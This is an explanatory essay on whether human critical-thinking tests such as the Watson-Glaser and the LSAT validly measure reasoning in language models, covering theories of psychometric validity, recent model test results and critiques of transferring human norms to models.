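# Can human critical-thinking tests validly measure reasoning in language models?

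## Critical-thinking tests and what makes a test valid

Critical thinking means judging claims and arguments by the reasons and evidence for them. Most definitions include both the skill and the disposition to use it. Psychologists and philosophers have tried to measure it for about a century. Goodwin Watson and Edward Glaser published early work in 1925 and 1937. Employers, law schools and universities now use later versions of their test, and several others, to select applicants or to check what students have learned.

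Language models now take the same tests and often outscore graduates on them. A language model writes its answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece, then chooses one and adds it to the text. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Whether a high score means the same for a language model as for a graduate depends on what it means for the graduate, which psychologists and philosophers still argue about.

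### The main instruments

In testing, an instrument is a test together with its instructions, scoring rules and norms (the scores of a comparison group), and an item is a single question or task in it. The Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal is the instrument employers use most. According to Pearson's *Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal III (WG-III)* (2020), a report by the test's publisher, each taker gets 40 items: 12 on recognizing assumptions, 12 on evaluating arguments and 16 on drawing conclusions. Some of the last group are inference items. The taker reads a short passage, treats it as true, and rates a proposed conclusion on a five-step scale. An invented item shows the form:

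> In January a town library stopped charging fines for late books. Over the next six months borrowers brought back 1,900 overdue books, against 700 in the same months of the previous year. The library kept its opening hours and its reminder notices as they were.
>
> Proposed inference: The end of the fines was the main reason for the rise in returns.
>
> (a) True  (b) Probably true  (c) Insufficient data  (d) Probably false  (e) False

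The answer key would list (b) as correct. The rise followed the change, and the passage rules out two rival causes, but others remain possible. For example, a local school might have run a book drive that spring. A test taker gets one point for (b) and none for any other answer, even (a), which is close. On the older fixed forms, the raw score is the total number of points. The current version draws its items at random from a bank, so the publisher scores it with a statistical model that adjusts for the difficulty of each test taker's items.

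The Cornell Critical Thinking Tests are also multiple-choice, with a Level X for schoolchildren and a Level Z for college students and adults. Their co-author, Robert Ennis, is wary of five-step ratings. In *Investigating and Assessing Multiple-Choice Critical Thinking Tests*, he prefers to ask takers only whether a piece of evidence supports a conclusion, counts against it, or does neither. The California Critical Thinking Skills Test is multiple-choice too, and gives sub-scores for analysis, inference, induction and other skills. The Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment has five parts, according to Lau and Chan's *Critical thinking assessment*: verbal reasoning, argument analysis, hypothesis testing, likelihood and uncertainty, and decision making and problem solving. Its takers work through everyday scenarios, and in the longer version they write a short answer before choosing among ready-made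 ones.

Other tests require extended writing. Takers of the Ennis-Weir Critical Thinking Essay Test read a letter to a newspaper editor that argues, in eight numbered paragraphs, for a ban on overnight street parking. They write a reply judging each paragraph and then the whole letter, and a grader awards points for each judgment. The Collegiate Learning Assessment (CLA), from the Council for Aid to Education, assigns the taker a job role. *A Serious Flaw in the Collegiate Learning Assessment [CLA] Test* (Possin, 2013) describes a sample task in which the taker is a consultant to a mayor whose opponent has said on television that hiring more police will only lead to more crime. The opponent cites a chart showing that counties with more officers per resident tend to have more crime. The taker receives letters, reports, clippings and tables, and writes a memo on the strengths and weaknesses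 of the opponent's case. In the current version, CLA+, the taker has an hour for this task and then answers multiple-choice questions.

The Law School Admission Test (LSAT) exists to select law students, but the tasks in its logical-reasoning part overlap heavily with those in the Watson-Glaser. Each logical-reasoning question has a short argument and five options, and the taker picks the one that, for example, states an assumption the argument needs, names its flaw or would most weaken it.

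All of these tests measure skill far better than disposition. A separate questionnaire, the California Critical Thinking Dispositions Inventory, is meant to measure disposition, and in it people agree or disagree with 75 statements about themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assessment*, almost 8,000 American students took both California tests, and their skill scores correlated only weakly with their disposition scores.

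### Building a test for people

A construct is an attribute that a test-maker wants to measure but cannot observe directly. Test-makers begin by defining the construct. For the Watson-Glaser, Pearson defines critical thinking as the ability to question assumptions, evaluate information and arguments objectively, and make logical and well-informed decisions.

*Watson-Glaser III Critical Thinking Appraisal User's Guide and Technical Manual* (Watson and Glaser, 2018) describes how the publisher built the third edition's item bank. Item writers drafted new questions, and reviewers rejected any whose topic or wording would be more familiar to some groups than to others, which left 349. The publisher tried these out on 1,563 people, most of them postgraduate students, in five trial forms of 120 items that also included some older items for comparison. It excluded the answers of people who had finished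 in under ten minutes or left more than half the items blank. It then dropped items that failed to separate high scorers from low scorers, and items on which a substantial share of the high scorers chose a wrong answer. The English-language bank now holds 295 items.

That last filter depends on the rest of the test. It will detect a single bad item, because people who do well on the other items get it wrong, but it won't detect a mistake repeated throughout the answer key.

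Reliability is the consistency of scores, which test-makers express as a number between 0 and 1. Watson and Glaser report an internal consistency of .83 for 147 working adults in the United States, meaning roughly that people who did well on some items tended to do well on the others. Pairs of equivalent forms correlated at .82 and .88. When 57 employees sat an earlier short form twice, on average 11 days apart, the two sets of scores correlated at .89. A reliability figure translates into a margin of error for one person's score:

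standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

On a scale with a standard deviation of 10, a reliability of .83 gives a standard error of measurement of 10 × √(1 − .83), or about 4.1 points. Someone who scores 50 therefore has a 95% band of roughly 42 to 58.

A test can be highly reliable and still be invalid. Ennis points out that a compass that always reads 180 degrees off is perfectly reliable in this sense. He also thinks that a broad test of critical thinking *should not* have very high internal consistency, because critical thinking involves different abilities and a person may be good at some and poor at others. He defends Cornell Level Z's average of only .67 across the studies he collected on this ground. The defence is reasonable, but it makes it hard to judge whether a given figure is mediocre or good.

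A raw score means little without norms, which show how a comparison group scored. The same Watson-Glaser score, such as 28 out of 40, can be well below average among people with graduate degrees and average among people who finished high school.

### Kinds of evidence for validity

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support treating a test's scores as a measure of the intended construct. Older textbooks treat the several kinds of evidence as separate types of validity.

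Content validity depends on how well a test's items cover what it is meant to measure. Ennis compared Cornell Level Z with his own list of what critical thinking includes and found items on induction, deduction, observation, the credibility of sources, assumptions and meaning. He found none on value judgments and none that directly test dispositions, so a high score does not show that a person is open-minded.

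Convergent validity is a test's agreement with other measures of the same or a similar construct. When 62 university students took both the Watson-Glaser and the Wechsler intelligence scale for adults, their total scores on the two tests correlated at .52, and their Watson-Glaser scores correlated at .60 with the Wechsler index of fluid reasoning.

Discriminant validity, by contrast, is a low correlation with measures of things the test should not be measuring. In the same students, Watson and Glaser report no significant correlation with processing speed, as one would hope for a test of how well people reason rather than how fast. But with only 62 students, the study could easily have missed a modest correlation. Their comparison with a test of numerical reasoning is even less conclusive. The correlation was .17 among 6,734 applicants at a large British finance company, or .29 after a correction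 for the narrow range of ability in the group, and .47 among 91 American adults. Watson and Glaser count both results as support because theory predicts a moderate correlation, but a prediction loose enough to fit both .17 and .47 would be hard to disprove.

Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome outside the test. It is usually called predictive validity when the outcome comes later. In the example closest to the test's real use, test scores correlated at .51 with exam results among 988 students on the training course for barristers in England and Wales.

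People often ask Ennis what a test's validity is, expecting a number. He answers that there is no such number. Correlations are evidence for validity, but someone still has to argue from them to a conclusion about whether the test is valid.

### Three accounts of construct validity

What such an argument would show is partly a philosophical question. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) distinguishes three influential answers.

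Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, the set of expected relations between the construct, other constructs and observable results. Researchers can therefore check a test of critical thinking without observing critical thinking directly. The theory might predict that people who have more of it will be less dogmatic, do better on logic problems and improve after good teaching. If scores fit these predictions, the test is measuring the construct. Otherwise, there is a problem with the test or the theory. Ennis defended the Cornell tests in a similar way, citing evidence that higher scorers were less dogmatic and that scores rose from one school grade to the next. Freiesleben's example of a mature network is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks such as syllogisms at the bottom,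 broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. It predicts how reasoning should correlate with related abilities such as working memory. The psychologist Denny Borsboom objects that few psychological terms, if any, have a network specific enough to identify only one thing.

Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane argued that validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, rather than to the test itself. Validating that interpretation means stating the assumptions that lead from the answers to the decision and finding evidence for each. An employer who turns away everyone below a cut-off assumes that the answer key is right, that the items sample the reasoning the job needs, that the applicant would score about the same next week, and that people below the cut-off would do worse at the work. Any of these assumptions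 can be false even if the others are true. The American professional standards for testing take this view, and so does Pearson, at least in writing. Ennis comes close to it, but he holds that a *test* can be valid, though only in a given situation, such as with college students under standard conditions. Borsboom objects that the approach mixes measurement with the ethics and consequences of testing until it is hard to say where validity is established. Freiesleben adds that it offers little help in working out what the construct is.

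Borsboom's own account, from 2004, requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. A thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature exists and differences in it cause differences in the reading. On this view, even a large correlation with exam grades can't establish that a critical-thinking test is valid, because many things other than critical thinking could produce it. Validity depends on the process that leads from the attribute to the answer. This account is the simplest of them and the hardest to satisfy. Reasoning in people at least plausibly has a basis in the brain, but psychologists disagree about whether constructs of this kind are real even in people.

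Suppose that Watson-Glaser scores predicted exam grades only because both reward exam skill. Borsboom would have to call the test invalid as a measure of critical thinking. Kane could still defend using the scores to select students, but not to describe the selected students as critical thinkers. Cronbach and Meehl would look for a prediction that distinguishes critical thinking from exam skill as the explanation for the scores, such as whether a course in reasoning raises them more than a course in exam technique.

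### Disputes over the tests as tests of people

In 1981 John McPeck argued that thinking is always thinking about something, and that the standards of good criticism come from the field in question. If he is right, there is no general skill of critical thinking, and general tests of it have nothing to measure. The philosopher Kevin Possin (2014) finds this absurd. In *Critique of the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal Test*, he replies that by the same reasoning nobody has ever learned to tie shoes, only to tie leather shoes, tennis shoes and brown shoes. Some forms of argument are valid whatever the subject. For example, if A implies B, and B is false, then A is false.

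That is enough to answer the extreme form of McPeck's claim, but it doesn't show how well people carry such skills from one field to another. The evidence on that is mixed. *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?*, a column from the American Federation of Teachers, describes the transfer found after thinking-skills programs as either absent or modest and short-lived. Ennis found four experiments with college students in which teaching critical thinking raised Level Z scores, with effects of 0.6 to 1.5 standard deviations where the investigators reported them. But those experiments measured improvement on the Cornell test itself, which is probably closer to the lessons than work in a laboratory or a courtroom would be.

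Davies calls the choice between a general and a subject-bound skill a false one, and the test items tend to support him. The first item of Cornell Level X requires a general kind of inference, but it also depends on the local knowledge that dust gathers in an unused hut. Because test takers may reasonably differ over such beliefs, Ennis treats anything above 85 percent agreement with the key as mastery on the induction and credibility sections.

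Possin thinks the Watson-Glaser targets some of the right skills, but his own objections are to its directions and its key. The directions for inference items explain "true" both as *definitely* true and as following beyond a reasonable doubt. Logicians associate the first with deduction, where true premises guarantee the conclusion, and the second with induction, where they only make it very likely. A taker fresh from a logic course may apply the stricter standard and lose points. On the library item, such a person might well choose "insufficient data". Ennis sees a similar problem in differences in what takers know. A novice may be justified in marking a conclusion true, a better-informed taker in marking it probably true, and an expert in asking for more evidence.

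Possin also finds errors in the key. The directions include a worked example about two hundred young teenagers who volunteered for a weekend conference on race relations and world peace. According to the key, it is only "probably true" that they were more interested in broad social problems than most people their age, since some may just have wanted a weekend away. Possin argues that this possibility doesn't raise a reasonable doubt, so the answer should be "true". That criticism is debatable, but the key to an older form contains a clear arithmetic error. For a school system with 52 classes of 10 to 40 pupils each, it gives the minimum number of pupils as 550 instead of 520. Later forms dropped the item.

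Possin concludes from this that the more people know about logic, the worse they might do on the test. This is a prediction based on the test's wording, as he gives no scores of trained logicians. His best support is that published experts on critical thinking have misread what some of the sections test. He also accuses the publisher of begging the question, because its evidence for content validity was essentially a statement that the tasks by their nature require critical thinking. The 2018 Watson and Glaser manual repeats that statement almost word for word. It also reports further correlations with course grades, but Possin had already discounted such evidence because general test-taking ability could produce those correlations.

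Possin objects to how the CLA is graded. The publisher had released a sample essay, as an example of high quality, on whether governments should spend money on preventing crime or on dealing with criminals afterwards. Possin found straw men, false dichotomies and a slippery slope in it, all in fluent prose, and concluded that the scorers were rewarding rhetoric. Testing specialists call this construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that come from something other than what the test is meant to measure. Most scorers had backgrounds in English or education, and he suspected that few had backgrounds in logic. By then a computer did the grading, with people checking 10% of the answers, and its scores correlated with those of human graders at .84 to .93. Possin took this to mean only that the computer was repeating the human graders' mistakes. He also noted that the instructions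 tell test takers to look for flaws and questionable assumptions, so the test can't show whether they would have looked unprompted.

Two members of the Council's staff responded, at least in private. On a conference call they described the criticisms as "ad hoc", which Possin took to mean that he had generalized from too few cases. He replied that the publisher itself had chosen those essays as models. One of the two, Jeffrey Steedle, explained by email that scorers train on real student answers at each of six score levels, use a list of valid points that the Council keeps updating, and may give credit for valid points not on it. *The seven red herrings about standardized assessments in higher education* (Benjamin, Miller and colleagues, 2012), to which the Council's president contributed, had debated such tests more generally the year before, too early to answer Possin. His sample was small,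 so it shows that a fallacious essay can pass for a model answer but not how often that happens.

More correlations would not settle complaints of this kind, because the doubt is about the thinking behind the answers. Stephen Norris and Ruth King examined that thinking directly in the 1980s, when they built a narrower test on judging which of two observation reports is more believable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they interviewed about 100 students about why they had chosen their answers, then adjusted the items over several rounds until right answers generally came from good thinking and wrong answers from poor thinking.

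## The case that scores mean the same for models as for people

Test-makers rarely hold interviews like those of Norris and King, and those who do hold them while developing the test. Once the test is in use, hardly anyone checks how test-takers reached their answers. A law firm that screens applicants with the Watson-Glaser sees forty answers and a score, and uses these to judge how well the applicant reasons. People who think that scores mean the same for language models ask why a model that gives the same answers should have to meet a stricter standard.

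### The argument from performance

Pearson defines critical thinking by what a person can do, without mentioning neurons, consciousness or a human upbringing. The test items also sample the skill unusually directly, because a test taker who finds the assumption that an argument needs has done a small piece of critical thinking. If a language model finds that assumption in an argument that was not in its training data, it has met the definition too. Anyone who still denies that the model has the skill needs a different definition or a reason to think it succeeded by luck or a trick.

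In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen made a broader version of this argument in the journal *Nature*. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they observe that in judging other people "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads". We go by what people say and do, and by the problems they solve. Their case relies on more than one test. Johnson, in their university's account of the article, describes three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation and basic literacy, then expert work such as olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields, then revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make. The best models have reached the first two tiers, and the four conclude that models have general intelligence insofar as individual people do, which is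 a much larger claim than a defender of critical-thinking scores needs.

In the comments on the Daily Nous report, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough table of stored replies could in principle pass any typed test, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. We trust a person's answers partly because we know that an unaided human brain produced them, and Maudlin counts that knowledge as evidence, not bias. A defender can accept much of this, since the law firm would also throw out the score of an applicant who had a copy of the answer key. We would then accept a score, from a person or a model, unless we had a specific reason to think that the answers came from somewhere else. A stored table is such a reason only for questions that could be in it, so it is important to test models with new ones. Maudlin would not be satisfied, because he thinks the table shows that good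 answers are never enough by themselves to show intelligence.

The argument is weaker where it extends the law firm's rule to models. The firm can ignore the applicant's thinking because others have already studied the thinking, grades and other test scores of similar people. No language model took part in the trials of the Watson-Glaser items, so applying the rule to a model assumes that the items measure the same skill in it, and a high total can't establish that. Critics who doubt that brains and machines are comparable at all would go further and deny that a model has any such skill to measure.

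### Scoring models on human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) apply human tests to models on a larger scale. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They derive ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, working memory and visual processing, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, and give each one 10% of the total score. For each ability they specify tasks, many adapted from tests for people, that anyone can use to grade a model by hand. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

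The ability closest to critical thinking is on-the-spot reasoning, which means solving new problems that learned habits alone will not solve. Of its ten points, four are for induction, two for deduction, two for working out what other people know or believe, one for planning, and one for adaptation, which requires discovering an unstated sorting rule from feedback. GPT-4 scored zero. GPT-5 scored seven, with full marks for deduction, planning and working out what others know or believe, half marks for induction, and none for adaptation.

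Hendrycks and colleagues take a more cautious position than the argument from performance alone. They usually treat success on a set of questions as necessary for an ability but not sufficient. Because companies sometimes train models on material very close to a test, they advise evaluators to reword the questions or use similar new ones. They also withhold credit for some successes. A model that can take in a very long text can process a whole software project at once, which makes up for its inability to store new memories. They call this a "capability contortion" and still give both models zero for long-term memory storage. This judgment is sensible, but it depends on *how* the model gets its results, which the argument from performance was supposed to leave out.

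*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also leaves open whether it is enough for a model to perform when prompted. This gap matters more for critical thinking, because a person who questions assumptions only when an exam requires it has the skill but not the disposition.

### Early results

The first reported Watson-Glaser result for a chatbot was anecdotal. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a student told the news site Legal Cheek that its answers had scored 70% on a mock version of the test within the time limit. Legal Cheek's *AI chatbot successfully answers Watson Glaser test* put the usual pass level at around 75%. The site then tried five questions of its own. ChatGPT got four right and missed the inference item, which uses the five-step scale that Possin and Ennis criticize. One missed item is not evidence of a pattern, and a mock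 test lacks the publisher's items and norms.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) ran an experiment with a related test, the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each of its short puzzles has a tempting wrong answer, so the test measures whether people check the first thing that comes to mind. The original puzzles and their solutions were probably in the models' training data, so the researchers created 150 new ones. In one of them, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The tempting answer is that the camera costs 40 cents, but the correct answer is 20 cents.

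People recruited online got 38% of the puzzles right. GPT-3-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, got 5% right and gave the tempting wrong answer to 80%. ChatGPT scored 59% with GPT-3.5 and 96% with GPT-4. When the researchers told the GPT-4 version to answer as briefly as possible, without explanation, it still got 88%.

These results are impressive, but the 150 puzzles follow only three patterns, so a newly worded puzzle isn't always a new problem. In one pattern, the question is how long some number of people take to make the same number of jackets, and a test taker can solve it by repeating the time given in the question. The older model's accuracy on that pattern rose from 2% to 92% after it was given two solved examples. A person could learn the same trick, and Hagendorff and colleagues compare the models' improvement to the intuition people may develop from having seen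 such puzzles before.

A high score on the LSAT is harder to get with a single trick. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-3.5 scores 149, at about the 40th percentile of human takers, and GPT-4 scores 163, at about the 88th. OpenAI did no training specifically for the exams in the report. The model had seen a minority of the exam problems in training, so OpenAI also scored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores.

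GPT-4 scored at the 88th percentile on the LSAT but got zero for on-the-spot reasoning. Coarse grading may explain some of the conflict, since deduction is worth only two points. But it would be very unusual for a law school applicant with that LSAT score to be incapable of any deduction or induction. At least one of the two scores therefore can't mean the same for GPT-4 as it would for a human test taker.

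### A perfect LSAT score

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) provides much better evidence because it includes new questions and several controls. It covers six large reasoning models and two small ones trained to imitate the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1, one of the six.

The main test was the April 2025 LSAT, with 50 logical-reasoning and 27 reading-comprehension questions. It took place after every model's knowledge cutoff, the date a developer gives for the end of a model's main training data. Ku also used ten older tests with 1,037 questions, 633 of them on logical reasoning, to detect differences too small to show up in 77 questions. The models received each question separately, even when several questions shared a reading passage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with a minimal prompt.

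| Model | Stated cutoff | New test: logical reasoning | New test: reading | New test: total | Older tests: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sep 2024 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Mar 2025 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jan 2025 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 98.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jul 2024 | 100.0 | 96.3 | 98.7 | 97.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Dec 2024 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
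| QwQ-32B | Nov 2024 | 92.0 | 92.6 | 92.2 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | Jul 2024 | 54.0 | 59.3 | 55.8 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | Dec 2023 | 46.0 | 66.7 | 53.2 | 63.2 |

Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered all 77 new questions correctly. A test-taker can miss one question on this test and still get the maximum score of 180, so GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 also scored 180. The median for students admitted to Harvard Law School is 174.

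Kimi K2 Thinking's perfect score of 77 was partly luck. It got 74 right with a different prompt and 75 on the first of five repeated samples. It answered 97.2% of questions correctly on the older tests, and at that rate it would get all 77 right about one time in nine (0.972⁷⁷ ≈ 0.11) if the questions were equally hard. With six strong models and several runs each, at least one perfect score was quite likely. The scores as a whole are more informative than the perfect one, and they are very high.

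### Prompts, shuffled options and repeated samples

A score might depend on the wording of the instructions, so Ku compared three prompts. One was a minimal request for the answer. Another told the model that it was an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and gave it a method to follow. The last required only a single letter in reply. No large model's total score differed significantly between prompts.

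A failure to find a difference may only mean that there was too little data. For the older tests, Ku therefore added equivalence tests, which a model passes only if the data rule out a difference of more than two percentage points in either direction. On total scores, five of the six large models passed for every pair of prompts. The results for the separate sections are weaker, and the paper's tables are inconsistent. The summary lists nine passes out of nine for Claude Opus 4 and eight for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the detailed breakdown shows eight for Claude and five for Gemini. Only GPT-5 has all nine in both.

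Models might also favour certain answer letters. When Ku shuffled the answer options on the older tests, no large model's total moved by more than 0.3 points, and between 0.5% and 6.2% of the large models' answers switched between right and wrong. The small models' totals barely moved either, but only because the changes cancelled out. Between 25% and 30% of their answers switched.

Next, Ku had each model answer every question five times and took its most common answer. This is a little like having a person retake the test. The large models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the older questions, and the majority vote raised none of their scores by as much as two points. Ku infers that their remaining errors are fixed, meaning that the models choose the same wrong option every time. The figures for GPT-5 don't support this. The vote corrected 18 of the about 28 wrong answers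 in its first sample, and those 18 look more like slips than gaps in ability.

These controls make it unlikely that the scores result from a favourable prompt, a bias toward one answer letter, or luck in sampling. But they can't distinguish reasoning from some other reliable way of finding the right option.

### Switching the reasoning off

Two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, let users switch off the reasoning trace. On the new test this cost GPT-5 four questions and Claude Opus 4 six. The older tests have enough questions to compare the two sections:

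| Model and section | Reasoning on (%) | Reasoning off (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, logical reasoning | 99.1 | 95.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5, reading | 98.5 | 95.8 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4, logical reasoning | 97.9 | 94.0 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4, reading | 97.8 | 97.5 | 0.2 |

The uneven loss for Claude Opus 4 is better evidence about reasoning than its total of 97.9%. A high total can have many causes, including memory of the questions and skill at spotting badly written options. A drop in the total would be weak evidence too, because switching off a feature that a model normally relies on might make it worse at everything. But then the reading score should also have fallen, and it hardly changed, even though it started at almost the same level and the questions have the same five-option format. The loss was mainly in the section that test-makers designed to require inference.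 Cronbach and Meehl wanted a theory of a construct to make specific predictions like this one, which could easily have failed.

For GPT-5 the pattern is much weaker. Ku tests each section separately and doesn't test the difference between them, but the published counts allow a rough calculation. For Claude Opus 4, the loss in logical reasoning exceeds the loss in reading by 3.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.1, which is unlikely to be chance. For GPT-5 the gap is 1.1 points with a standard error of about 1.2, which is compatible with no gap, so the study's best evidence comes from Claude Opus 4 alone.

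It is also evidence about only a small part of the score, because with the reasoning trace off, both models still got at least 94% of the logical-reasoning questions right. They may have done some reasoning in the visible answer, since the minimal prompt didn't forbid an explanation, or they may not have needed written steps for most questions. The two small models write long traces in the same style as DeepSeek-R1 and still miss over a third of the questions, so a trace doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Ku also tried grading the traces themselves, but the soundness of the written steps doesn't show whether they raise the score.

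### How far the LSAT evidence reaches

The study has one author and covers one multiple-choice test. That format avoids the grading disputes that arise with essay tests such as the Ennis-Weir, but the models never had to construct their own arguments. The new test is also small, so a score of 76 out of 77 is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 93%, and a single reading question is worth almost four percentage points of its section's score.

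The older tests are large enough but may be familiar to the models. According to *Disclosed and Nondisclosed LSATs* by LSAC, the council that runs the exam, more than 75 test forms have been released and are widely available. Ku replies that a model relying on memory should do better on the older tests than on the new one. None of the six large models scored more than 2.5 points higher on the older tests, and three scored higher on the new one. This is reasonable evidence against memory as the main explanation, provided the models had not already seen the new test.

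The stated cutoffs don't quite guarantee that, because they apply to the main training data, and developers may use more recent material in later stages, including the training that turns a language model into a reasoning model. The April 2025 test seems to have become public around late October 2025, when whelp (2025), in *New PTs released*, asked on a test-preparation site when the newly released tests would appear there. A model finished by then is unlikely to have trained on the official release, but the stated cutoff alone doesn't rule this out for models finished later.

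Ku ends with an argument from the LSAT's record with people. LSAT scores are the strongest single predictor of first-year law school grades, so a 180 is one of the best-validated signs of exceptional analytic ability in a person. But that record comes entirely from students, and the study has no similar evidence about what a model that scores 180 can do outside the test. Using the students' record to interpret the model's score assumes that the score means the same for both.

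## The case that human tests do not transfer to models

In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that reading a model's LSAT score as if it were a student's is an ontological error, meaning a mistake about what kind of thing one is measuring. Their main examples are personality questionnaires, but they apply the argument to intelligence tests and academic exams too.

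### Calibration on people

Scores on human tests get their meaning from data about people. Test-makers derive the trait from how people behave and choose the items by how a sample of people answers them. These steps let them treat the score of a new person from the same population as an amount of the trait. A language model can take the same test, but the behavior of language models was not used to derive the trait or choose the items.

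Sühr and colleagues see two problems with this. One is population mismatch. Test-makers calibrated the items on a population that does not include the model, so the relation they found between answers and trait may not hold for it. They already respect such limits among people, and would not give young children the SAT, which is meant for older adolescents. The choice of items also depends on the sample, because test-makers keep items that detect the mistakes people make. In the Watson-Glaser trials, an item that every postgraduate got right would not have distinguished between them, so the publisher would have dropped it, even if language models often got it wrong.

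A model's percentile depends on which people it is compared with. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* reports that an MIT researcher found the comparison may have been with people who had already failed the exam at least once.

The other problem, construct mismatch, would remain even if the items worked equally well for models. Psychologists derived the trait itself from the behaviour of people, who have bodies and live in societies. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, give the example of processing speed, which is a sign of intelligence in people, whereas small language models usually run faster than large ones without being more intelligent. An employer who sees a good critical-thinking score expects the applicant to also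 notice a bad argument in a meeting. That expectation relies on links between abilities, which researchers have studied in people with mixed results. In a model, those links may be weaker, stronger or absent.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that a model's score on a human test lacks its usual meaning until someone has validated the test again with models. That validation includes checking for measurement invariance, the property that test-takers from different groups have the same distribution of scores if they have the same level of what the test measures. In their example, a personality questionnaire fails this check for GPT-4.

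### The heart-rate monitor

Sühr and colleagues compare using human tests on language models to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

The robot analogy shows that an instrument can give a reading for something that lacks the attribute being measured, but it doesn't show that models lack the ability to reason. We know the robot has no pulse because its builders gave it no heart, and we have no comparable knowledge about reasoning in models. Sühr and colleagues likewise concede that nobody can prove models lack a personality, and they write that researchers can only examine whether the human theory explains the models' answers.

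The analogy also suits some tests better than others. A monitor picks up a signal from a hidden cause, much as psychologists infer extraversion from a ticked box on a questionnaire. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) offers a better comparison for reasoning tests. Digital and mechanical clocks both tell the time, but they do it differently, so a shared result is no evidence of a shared mechanism. Someone who only wants to know the hour needn't care about the mechanism, but it matters for predicting failures, since a mechanical clock stops when nobody winds it and a digital one stops when its battery runs out. Similarly, a model that picks out the flaw in an LSAT argument has succeeded at that task, however it did so, but we can't assume that it will go wrong where a person would.

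### Comparisons that could hardly have failed

Passing a test supports a theory only if the theory could have failed it. Sühr and colleagues take this principle from Paul Meehl, who wanted researchers to put their theories in "grave danger". A study has low experimental risk when it would probably have produced the same result even if the theory were false.

A model's average scores on a personality test can be close to human ones even if its answers don't depend on the questions. On a five-point scale, the human averages for the five main traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 in one reference sample. Suppose a model answers "agree a little", worth 4 points, to everything. If half the items are reverse-keyed, so that agreeing earns 2 points instead of 4, its average is (4 + 2) / 2 = 3, which is within the range of the human averages. A researcher who took this as evidence of a human-like personality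 would be wrong, and if the average had been very different, the researcher could still have said that the model had another personality.

A good critical-thinking score is harder to get by accident. A model that always chose the same letter on the LSAT would get about a fifth of the questions right, and weaker models miss many of them. The claim that a model can answer such questions could therefore have been proved false, and for some models it was.

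The claim that a model answers the test questions *by reasoning* was much harder to refute. A low score might have counted against it, but its defenders could have blamed the prompt or the lack of room to write out steps. A high score is equally consistent with reasoning and with other explanations, such as memory. A correlation with other reasoning benchmarks would add little since, as Sühr and colleagues point out, such benchmarks may agree only because they all reflect a model's size and the amount of its training data.

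A riskier test would use items for which reasoning and the rival explanations predict different answers. *Six Fallacies* gives a suitable rule, that a model's output should change when something relevant to the task changes and stay the same otherwise. In the example of the library that stopped charging fines, it was "probably true" that ending the fines was the main reason for the rise in returned books. If the passage also said that a neighbouring town kept its fines and saw the same rise, someone who is reasoning should no longer answer "probably true". If instead the library became a tool-hire shop and the books became drills, the answer should not change. A model that ignored the neighbouring town, or changed its answer because of the drills, would fail the test, however well it did on the standard items. Ku's test of Claude Opus 4 with the reasoning trace switched off carried some risk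 of this kind.

### Lessons from animals, babies and training

Psychologists who study animals and babies have long needed such controls. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 keynote at the AI conference NeurIPS, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that people who test AI should use the same controls. One of her examples is Clever Hans, a horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Official investigators concluded in 1904 that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been responding to tiny changes in the questioner's expression that showed him when to stop tapping.

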